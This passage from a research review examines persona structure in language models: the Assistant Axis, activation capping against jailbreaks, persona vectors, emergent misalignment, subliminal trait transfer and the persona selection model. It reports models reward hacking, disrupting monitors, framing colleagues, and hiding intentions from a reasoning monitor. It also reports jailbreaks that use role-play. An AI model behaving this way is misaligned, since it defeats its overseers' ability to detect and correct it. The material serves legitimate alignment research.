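Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis separately from the first component, as the average hidden state of the default Assistant minus the average of the "fully" role-playing vectors. They recommend this definition because the first component doesn't always have the same meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it did not place the Assistant at one end. Even in the three main models, the cosine similarity between the axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer, so the angle between them could be almost 45 degrees. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions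 would almost never be this close, but the axis and the first component are not interchangeable. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which examines the internal features behind role-play, uses a similar contrast as a measuring scale and does not treat it as the unique direction of the Assistant.

The design of the experiment may have made this axis more prominent. The "fully" and "somewhat" versions of a role differ mainly in whether the model still identifies as an AI, so including both adds variance in that respect. The design cannot be the whole explanation, because the trait vectors had no such split and their first component also ran from traits expected of an assistant, such as conscientiousness, to traits such as flippancy.

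Something like the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma's role-playing responses through its base model and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. Both models processed the same text, so this shows that the base model distinguishes written characters in much the same way, but not that it would play them if prompted to.

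In a second test, the researchers took the axis from post-trained models and added it to the hidden states of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while these completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end led the models to describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore appears to start as a distinction between human characters and to become associated with AI during post-training.

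### Steering, drift and capping

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states during generation, to test whether the direction affects behaviour or only accompanies it. Lu and colleagues gave the post-trained models 50 roles close to the Assistant and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Qwen normally gave its own name when playing a debugger, but when steered away from the Assistant it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. It may also take the hidden states outside their normal range, so this style may not belong to any character the model would play without steering.

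They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request, and they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a character. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful responses, mostly replacing them with harmless answers rather than refusals. Steering the other way slightly increased harmful responses.

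The axis also tracks changes within a conversation. Three other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Lu and colleagues call this "persona drift", though the evidence suggests that a model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on a gradual loss of character. That message's content predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous response. In a conversation that began with a jailbreak, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual range.

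The model was more likely to give harmful responses when its position was far from the Assistant, but distance predicted them only roughly. After a first turn in which the model played some role, its position correlated with the rate of harmful responses on the next turn at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining 15% to 27% of the variance. The angel and demon roles, for example, are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

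Activation capping changes the hidden state only when it falls too far from the Assistant end. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the threshold, the update is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for a hidden state's component along the axis. If $\tau$ is 5, a hidden state with a component of 2 has $3v$ added to it, which raises the component to 5, while one with a component of 7 stays the same.

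Lu and colleagues applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary. Given the success rates above, about a quarter to a third of these jailbreaks would still work after a 60% reduction.

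The result shows that the axis has a causal effect, but the size of the benefit is less certain. The researchers picked the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these jailbreaks and benchmarks, which tends to overstate how well the chosen settings work. The threshold was also close to the Assistant's average position on the axis. Many ordinary responses probably fall below it, so capping may interfere with them more often than its description suggests.

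They also replayed a few long conversations with capping on. In one, a simulated user in distress withdrew from other people, and the original Llama endorsed the withdrawal. The capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with others. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the replay does not show how the conversation would have continued once the model's answers changed.

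### Directions for single traits

Persona space begins with many characters, whereas a persona vector begins with one named trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models. The researcher writes one set of prompts that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it, and the model responds to both. A judge scores each response for the trait and for coherence. The persona vector is the difference between the average hidden states of the responses that pass:

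$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

Both sets use the same questions, so most of the questions' effect cancels out. The dataset can be small. For example, *Persona Matters* (2026), which studies how steering affects the writing and marking of short answers, uses 20 questions and five versions of each instruction, and keeps only responses that score at least 50 out of 100.

Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it. Lambert points out that subtraction could therefore counter a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

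Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four such vectors, for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, through 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Base models do not reliably follow system prompts, so the prompts described a character called Alex and a situation for the model to continue. The typical length of a hidden state changes during training, so the researchers scaled each push to match:

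$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of the hidden states in the model being steered. With $c = 0.1$, the push is a tenth of that length at every checkpoint.

The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

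Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the fully post-trained model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees. A push at that angle still has about 30% of its length along the final direction, which could be enough to produce the effect. Part of the direction therefore forms early and survives, and the rest develops later. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that the same direction persists through all later training is too strong. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the overall pattern was similar, but evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

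A trait can also have more than one valid vector. The researchers extracted vectors for evil from character descriptions, dialogue, narration and a mixture of the three. Steering with these vectors raised the average evil score by 9.9 to 12.8 points, from a baseline of 1.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, although the prompts brought out different aspects of evil.

### What the component count depends on

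One persona vector cannot show how many directions character has, and the number of vectors in a collection limits how many directions it can reveal. This limit matters most for small collections. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) found an effective rank between 1.85 and 3.74 for the vectors of eight personas that appear in models' reasoning, such as "explorer". This shows that the vectors overlap, but not how many styles of reasoning a model has, because eight vectors cannot have an effective rank above eight.

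The choice of roles affects how many components we need and what they represent, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model's characters vary in formality and honesty, and we choose 100 roles. If 90 of them lie at $+1$ or $-1$ in formality and are neutral in honesty, and the other ten do the reverse, formality accounts for 90% of the variance, so one component is enough to pass the 70% mark. With 50 roles of each kind, we need two components. With ten formality roles and 90 honesty roles, we need only one again, but now it represents honesty.

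The same thing happens with real models. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) used eight deceptive roles, such as "spin doctor", seven honest ones, such as "whistleblower", and a default assistant. The first component in Llama 3.2 3B separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) analysed personas that included refusal, frustration, national cultures, and writing in emoji or capitals. The third component captured differences in style, with emoji and capitals at opposite ends.

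A larger and more systematic list reduces this problem. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used 385 pairs of opposite traits, such as "cruel" and "kind", from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the first component accounted for 37% of the variance and mainly concerned intellectual competence, while the second accounted for 22% and mainly concerned warmth. The third accounted for less than 10%, so it takes at least four components to account for 70%, about as many as Lu and colleagues needed for traits.

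Psychologists have long found that people judge one another mainly by competence and warmth, so these components are probably not just a product of the prompts. Geng and colleagues also measured how strongly each pair of traits was related in the human ratings and in the model, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.77. Many of the prompts named a famous character, so some of the agreement could come from the model's knowledge of those characters. When the prompts named only the trait, the correlation on a subset of 220 traits fell from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still far above chance.

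Averaging over the questions also lowers the number of directions found, because it shrinks any aspect of character that appears only in certain situations. If a role moves the hidden state by 10 units on one question and not at all on the other 239, its average moves by only 0.04 units. Two characters who differ only in how they react to betrayal could have almost identical averages. Small groups of responses raise the number, because an average of ten responses still contains a lot of noise, which adds directions.

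Variance is as poor a guide to behaviour here as it was for the leading directions on SciQ. Lu and colleagues prevented fewer harmful responses by capping hidden states along the first component than by capping them along the Assistant Axis. Similarly, whatever separates the angel from the demon matters greatly for harm, but it is not their distance from the Assistant. The count of 4 to 19 is best read as the number of directions that summarise how these averaged role vectors differ.

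### Checks on a persona space

A researcher can test whether the components describe characters in general by finding them on some roles and applying them to others. Let $\bar x$ be the mean of the first set of role vectors and let the columns of $U_k$ be its first $k$ components. For the held-out role vectors $x_j$, the share of variance that these components capture is

$$\frac{\sum_j \lVert U_k^\top(x_j-\bar x)\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert x_j-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

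If this share is 70% for the original roles but 40% for the new ones, $k$ directions are too few to describe characters in general. Similar roles, such as the swarm and the hive, should stay on the same side of the split, as should the "fully" and "somewhat" versions of a role. Otherwise some held-out roles will be too similar to the original ones to count as new.

In a harder test, Geng and colleagues used a new kind of text, quotations from 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. They ran the quotations through the model and compared the hidden states with the 385 trait directions. The median correlation between a character's resulting profile and the human ratings was 0.33, and 95% of the correlations were positive. The method tended to fail for characters whose speech gives a misleading impression. Little John's blunt lines, for example, made him seem cold. The directions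 therefore apply to new text, but they partly measure how someone talks.

Mahadik and Skapars tested their components on ten datasets of deceptive or sycophantic responses. They trained simple classifiers on one dataset and applied them to another. For most pairs, classifiers that used only the first three persona components did better than those that used the whole hidden state, although they sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. For components built from deceptive and sycophantic roles together, Mahadik and Skapars also ran the comparison with random subspaces. This control matters because reducing the number of dimensions can help a classifier generalise, regardless of which directions are kept.

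Repeating the count on random subsets of roles shows how much it depends on particular characters. If the count keeps rising as the researcher adds roles, the list is too short to give a stable count. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) measured the participation ratio of 1,000 persona vectors in Qwen3-235B before and after training on insecure code, which can cause misbehaviour well beyond coding. The participation ratio fell by 10.5% at the final layer. They estimated the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on 60 random draws of 80% of the personas, using the same draws for every version of the model.

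These draws overlap heavily, so they understate the uncertainty. For a simple average, they would vary only about half as much as fresh samples of 1,000 personas. They also don't measure variation between training runs, and Costa and Vicente had only one run for each type of training data.

A second set of prompts can test the directions as well as their number. Role space and trait space each need four components in Gemma, but these could be two different sets of four. The subspace overlap $S$, used earlier to compare models before and after training, would measure how similar the two sets are. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) finds the components of vectors that represent tools and compares their number with two useful baselines, the counts for random points and for matched prompts. A persona study could likewise use system prompts that vary in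 wording but not in character, to see how many components wording alone produces.

The later components of persona space still need causal tests. Lu and colleagues named them by inspecting the roles at either end of each component, and acknowledge that a more rigorous interpretation would require steering. A good test would predict each component's effect before steering, use questions that were not used to find the component, and compare the result with steering by a random vector of equal length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran such random controls for their trait vectors. Removing a component would test whether the model needs it to play the roles at its two ends.

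## Testing whether training one behaviour changes others

Persona components describe how a model's hidden states differ between the characters it plays, but not whether its traits change together during training. To test this, researchers train a model on one narrow behaviour and then measure many others that are absent from the training data.

### Counting the factors behind a change

Suppose we carry out several narrow trainings and score the model on many behaviours after each. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the score on behaviour $j$ after training $i$, minus the score after a matched control training. If $k$ factors drive the changes, then

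$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{k} a_{im}\,b_{mj},$$

where $a_{im}$ is how far training $i$ moves factor $m$, and $b_{mj}$ is how strongly behaviour $j$ responds to that factor. In an invented example, training on insecure code raises deception by 4 points and hostility by 2, while training on bad medical advice raises them by 20 and 10. One factor explains both results, and the medical advice moves it five times as far. If training on flattery raises deception by 5 points and leaves hostility alone, we need a second factor.

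The number of kinds of training we compare limits how many factors we can detect, just as the number of role vectors limits how many directions of character we can find. A broad effect from one dataset can therefore show that behaviours are coupled, but not how many factors couple them. A proper test would fit the factors on some kinds of training, measure a few behaviours after a new kind, and use them to predict the other behaviours. The experiments below each use only a few kinds of training, so they are mostly evidence about coupling.

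### Misalignment from insecure code

The best-known case of training one behaviour and changing others is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. The training set pairs 6,000 ordinary coding requests with code that contains undisclosed security flaws. After training, the model answers eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and a judge model scores each answer for alignment and coherence. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with about 50% of GPT-4.1's and 4.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's. The misaligned answers ranged from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity.

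*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The educational control is more informative because it keeps the security flaws but changes the apparent reason for writing them. Learning to produce flawed code is therefore not enough to cause the broader change.

The number of behaviours that change together also depends on the training method, so it is not a fixed property of the dataset or of the model before training. Drake and Eberstadt compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the weights and trains a small addition to them. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, with the same insecure code, 3.4% of all answers were coherent and misaligned after LoRA, but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical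 advice, which is openly harmful, gave about 19%.

One direction in the hidden states accounts for part of the effect. When Drake and Eberstadt extracted it from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining, the second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on openly harmful data cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. The remaining misalignment could come from other directions or from an imperfect estimate of this one.

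Emergent misalignment is also uneven across questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's hidden states on the evaluation prompts before narrow training could be used to predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. The training also shifted hidden states for training and evaluation prompts in overlapping subspaces. Both findings suggest that the spread of misbehaviour follows structure already in the model, though a single scale from good to bad may not capture all of that structure.

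### Misalignment after learned cheating

Insecure code is an artificial training set, but ordinary reinforcement learning can also change behaviours it wasn't meant to train. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in the company's own coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations.

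Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). In one version, they trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks, then gave them programming problems where the hacks worked. Both Olmo 3 models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in the four runs where models learned to cheat. The average covers six evaluations, and judging by the figures, the two not listed appear to have been at zero.

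| Run | Average | Betley and colleagues' questions | Other alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |

In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for more than four fifths of the average. A single factor of general malice also fits the table poorly, because in both models the run with the higher rate of framing a colleague had the lower rate of disrupting the monitor. The differences in monitor disruption are small enough that they may be due to chance.

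Each control run used the same reinforcement learning but with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its control had also become slightly misaligned. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents alone raised misalignment, before any reinforcement learning. When Golechha and colleagues also described the hacks in the prompt, all the models learned to cheat, but GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned. Learned cheating can therefore spread to other behaviour, but not reliably in open models.

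### Traits that travel through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that contain no examples of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the result. The student then tended to choose owls when asked for its favourite animal. The effect mostly disappeared when the student started from a different model.

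Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a single direction. Let $h$ be the original model's hidden state for a prompt $x$ after a system prompt $s$. The teacher's vector is the average shift that the trait prompt causes, and the student's vector is the average shift that training causes:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],\qquad v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big].$$

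The teacher's and student's vectors became closely aligned during training. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even with the trait prompt still in place. Adding the vector without a trait prompt produced numbers that transmitted the trait. In the trained student, resetting the component along the student's vector to its original value removed over half of the effect, so this component does not explain all of it.

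This account explains why some traits fail to transfer. Across 16 animals, the student tended to acquire a stronger preference when the teacher's vector was better at steering the original model (correlation 0.75). Preferences for the four animals where steering never worked did not transfer at all. The account also suggests why the student must be the same model as the teacher. A vector affects number sequences in ways specific to the model it came from, and only these effects remain after filtering.

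A second account uses logits. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, build on the approximate low rank of the extended logit matrix. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from an ordinary dataset of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x_i$, a preferred response $y_i^+$ and a rejected one $y_i^-$. It scores each pair by how much a trait prompt $s^*$ would increase the teacher's preference for the first response:

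$$w_i = \log\frac{p(y_i^+\mid x_i,s^*)}{p(y_i^-\mid x_i,s^*)}-\log\frac{p(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{p(y_i^-\mid x_i)}.$$

After adjusting for length, the method keeps the highest-scoring pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that DPO on these pairs strengthens the trait more than DPO on a random subset, and reports that the effect transfers to different student models.

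If log-probabilities are roughly linear in a shared set of factors, each selected pair pushes the student slightly towards the state that the trait prompt would produce. Such weak correlations can add up, according to lecture notes from MIT. If each pair pushes by 0.02 in the trait's direction and by 1 in a random direction, then over 10,000 pairs the pushes towards the trait add up to 200, while the random pushes mostly cancel and leave about 100. The overlap that Golowich and colleagues found between different models' logit matrices could explain why these effects transfer between models while those of number sequences do not.

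Neither account shows that a model has few traits. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students learned the teacher's vector even when it was random and had no recognisable meaning. The same process would work just as well if traits occupied thousands of independent directions.

### How small a weight change is enough

The idea that fine-tuning has a low dimension is older than these experiments. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted all of a model's weights $\theta$ to

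$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and training can change only the short vector $z$. With 200 numbers in $z$, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of recognising paraphrases. This "intrinsic dimension" counts the adjustable numbers a task requires, so it is a different quantity from the intrinsic dimension of a cloud of hidden states.

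LoRA restricts the change in another way. It replaces each weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-one change has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. That can be enough for emergent misalignment, since Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from a rank-one fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B.

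Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the LoRA rank used in subliminal learning. As rank increased, the effect usually rose and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Below rank 64, the leading singular vector of each learned change recovered most of the effect. Even a rank-one change sometimes worked, raising the share of answers that named wolves from a baseline of 9% to 39% when the system prompt called the model "Claude". But a rank-one change has one direction per weight matrix, and a model of this size has nearly 200 matrices, so the whole change could still have many parts.

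The effect also occurs without LoRA, so the title's claim that it is an artefact of LoRA is too strong. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replaced the teacher's prompt with a steering vector trained to make a chosen phrase likely. The trait then transferred under full fine-tuning too, and with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found insufficient. It also transferred in Llama and Phi models, where it had not transferred from prompted teachers. The results probably differ because a trained vector leaves a stronger signal in the numbers the teacher generates. They also cite a finding by Feng (2026) that ordinary subliminal learning occurs at every LoRA rank when the learning rate and amount of data suit that rank.

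In their smallest intervention, Morgulis and Hewitt froze every weight and used the teacher's numbers to train a single vector that is added to the hidden states. The trained vector closely matched the teacher's original vector, and steering with it led the model to reveal the hidden bias in words.

Nief and colleagues' finding that the effect depends on context is harder to dismiss. After rank-32 training with Qwen's default system prompt, the student named wolves in 50% of answers with that prompt but in 13% with no system prompt. An evaluation that uses one fixed prompt can therefore miss a trait or make a narrow association look like a general one.

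Producing a behaviour with a small change to a model is weak evidence that the space of behaviours is small, because a thousand traits might each need only one direction, but a different one for each trait. Low-rank training may also cause some of the coupling observed between behaviours. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model with few trainable parameters fits insecure code by reusing an existing malicious character, while full fine-tuning has room to learn the code alone. Their result for Qwen2.5-32B fits this explanation, so a study that tests for coupling should use both low-rank training and full fine-tuning.

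### Training on beneficial traits

Good behaviour might spread in the same way that bad behaviour can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote synthetic conversations covering 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, and rewarded responses that showed the relevant trait. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement learning run. The baseline used the same amount of computing power and only standard data.

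The trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were significant. In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on a set of impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

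The gains seem to come from the reward rather than the choice of conversations. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. Refusals rose from 13% to 24% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, but when neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The average gain was smaller (3.6 points) on 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, so the model may behave somewhat better when a prompt looks like a test.

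This is strong evidence that the training generalises across subjects, but weaker evidence that different traits are coupled, because the training rewarded honesty and caution and many of the evaluations measure those same traits in new settings. The 53 evaluations also overlap, so their results are not independent. The error bars cover variation between sampled responses but not between training runs.

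Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment evaluation fell by 0.08, while the score of a model from before reinforcement learning fell by 0.36. They point out that this comparison cannot separate the effect of the beneficial traits from the effect of any long run of reinforcement learning.

### Factors across different models

Another way to look for shared factors is to compare many existing models without training any. The researcher makes a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds its principal components. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variance in scores on standard capability benchmarks.

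Alignment scores correlate much less with one another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between pairs of alignment evaluations. The first component accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% when they shuffled the scores, so the evaluations do share some structure, though only a modest amount. The shuffled baseline is high, probably because they compared few models.

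The first component probably doesn't measure general alignment either. If $p$ evaluations have an average correlation of $r$, a component that weights them all equally accounts for a share $(1+(p-1)r)/p$ of the variance. With 50 evaluations and $r = 0.107$, that is about 12%. The first component accounts for 28%, so it must weight some evaluations much more than others or give some of them weights of opposite sign.

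A factor across models also differs from a dimension within one model. Suppose coding and chemistry depend on entirely separate parts of every model, but each new release has more training data for both. The scores will rise together and one factor will explain them, even though training a given model on chemistry would not improve its coding. Conversely, if every model is equally prone to flattery, comparing their scores can't reveal a link between flattery and dishonesty, even if the two are tightly coupled inside each model. Finding out whether two behaviours are coupled within a model requires intervening on that model.

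### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for why training one behaviour can change others. A model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires predicting the people who wrote it or appear in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who would respond that way.

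Bayes' rule makes the idea concrete. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$,

$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y)\ \propto\ P(y\mid x,\text{persona})\,P(\text{persona}).$$

Suppose a model initially gives 98% probability to a careful assistant, 1% to a malicious one and 1% to an incompetent one. The careful assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, and the other two each do so half the time. One insecure answer reduces the careful assistant's probability to 49%, and a second reduces it to 2%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three would have written it and the probabilities would hardly have changed. This explains the result of the educational control and the effect of "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompts explicitly request the bad behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt used such prompts, the misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to zero.

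Evidence from inside models also supports the theory. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that strengthened or suppressed emergent misalignment when they steered with it. In pretraining text, the same feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. The Assistant Axis also exists in base models, which fits the theory.

Taken literally, however, the calculation implies that 6,000 insecure answers should have eliminated the careful assistant, yet most of GPT-4o's answers remained aligned. Perhaps the model adopted a character who writes insecure code but is otherwise decent. To predict a rate of misaligned answers, though, the theory would have to include such characters in advance. The different results from LoRA and full fine-tuning are also a problem for the theory, because both methods used the same training data. Marks and colleagues themselves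 think that describing fine-tuning as only this kind of update is too strong.

### A thousand dimensions, and where bad behaviour might go

Africa and Irving hope that about a thousand dimensions describe how behaviours couple, but they have not measured this number, and none of the experiments above estimates it. A table of training effects would need at least a thousand different trainings to reveal that many factors.

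Africa and Irving also give the main objection to their own plan. Correcting a thousand visible dimensions might push bad behaviour into another thousand, since the weights leave plenty of room. For example, suppose the strength of a harmful behaviour is $z_1+z_2$, and we can measure only $z_1$. If training rewards a strength of 1 while we hold $z_1$ at zero, it can set $z_2$ to 1. Our measurement then looks perfect, but the behaviour is unchanged. They cite a real case in which training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions and did not stop the reward hacking. They recommend keeping optimisation pressure away from whatever researchers use to observe the model.

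Experiments with the misalignment direction give mixed support to this worry. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) removed selected directions while training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt report that misalignment fell about tenfold, even though the directions were no longer removed during evaluation. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. In the 7B model it rose from about 24% to 50%, while steering in random directions caused no increase. The harmful behaviour may have moved into other directions, or training may have compensated for the steering by moving further along the same direction, which would need a different remedy.

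A researcher could tell these apart by correcting one set of directions, then measuring both those directions and some behaviours that were not used to find them. If the directions stay corrected but the behaviours return, the objection is right in that case.

The objection matters less if all of a model's purposeful behaviour comes from personas, because bad behaviour would then have no other source. Marks and colleagues leave open whether it does. On what they call the "operating system" view, the network only simulates characters, and only the characters pursue goals. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the intermediate "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. Such a model could deceive without any character lying. For example, a model trained to deny knowledge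 of the 2024 Olympics might switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020.

One of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate these views. They wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, and had the model complete the message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model gave each outcome a probability of about one half. The Assistant's preferences thus affect text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. This could happen because the network has its own goals, or because it is a simulator and the Assistant's traits affect how it simulates other characters.

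Better evidence would come from training a model on a goal that no single character holds, such as keeping users engaged. If the model develops a router, each response will look like it came from an ordinary character, but the model will switch characters between turns in whatever way keeps the user talking. Averaging the persona coordinates would hide this, so researchers would have to track them response by response. Researchers could also reset a misbehaving model's persona coordinates to their values before training, much as Blank and colleagues did for one trait, and measure what misbehaviour remains. Some probably would remain, if only because the coordinates are imperfect. The remaining misbehaviour would count against the persona account if it consistently served the same goal across unrelated tasks and adding more persona directions did not remove it.

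## Estimating how many different responses a model gives

Researchers measure variety in a model's responses separately from variety in its character. They usually send the model the same prompt many times and count the different responses. Long responses almost never match word for word, so the count depends on the rule for deciding when two responses are the same.

### When two responses are the same

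Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" four times, with "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Canberra, which lies inland" and "Sydney". The number of different answers could be anything from one to four, depending on which differences count.

| Rule | Two answers are the same if | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | they use the same words | 4 |
| Logic | each follows from the other | 3 |
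| Correctness | both are right or both are wrong | 2 |
| Meaning | their embeddings are close enough | 1 to 4 |

The logical rule relies on natural language inference models, which predict whether one statement follows from another. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes these models as a way to measure the variety of propositions or opinions. The correctness rule suits maths problems but can't distinguish between two good stories. To apply the rule based on meaning, researchers use an embedding model to turn each response into a vector, then compare the vectors by cosine similarity. A loose similarity threshold would count all four answers as one, since each names an Australian city.

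Embedding similarity is a common way to compare responses, but it agrees only loosely with human judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated 90 pairs of responses. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning, compared with 0.606 for a method that used the same embedding model to match individual sentences. Even BLEU, which only measures shared word sequences, reached 0.538. With so few pairs, these differences are imprecise.

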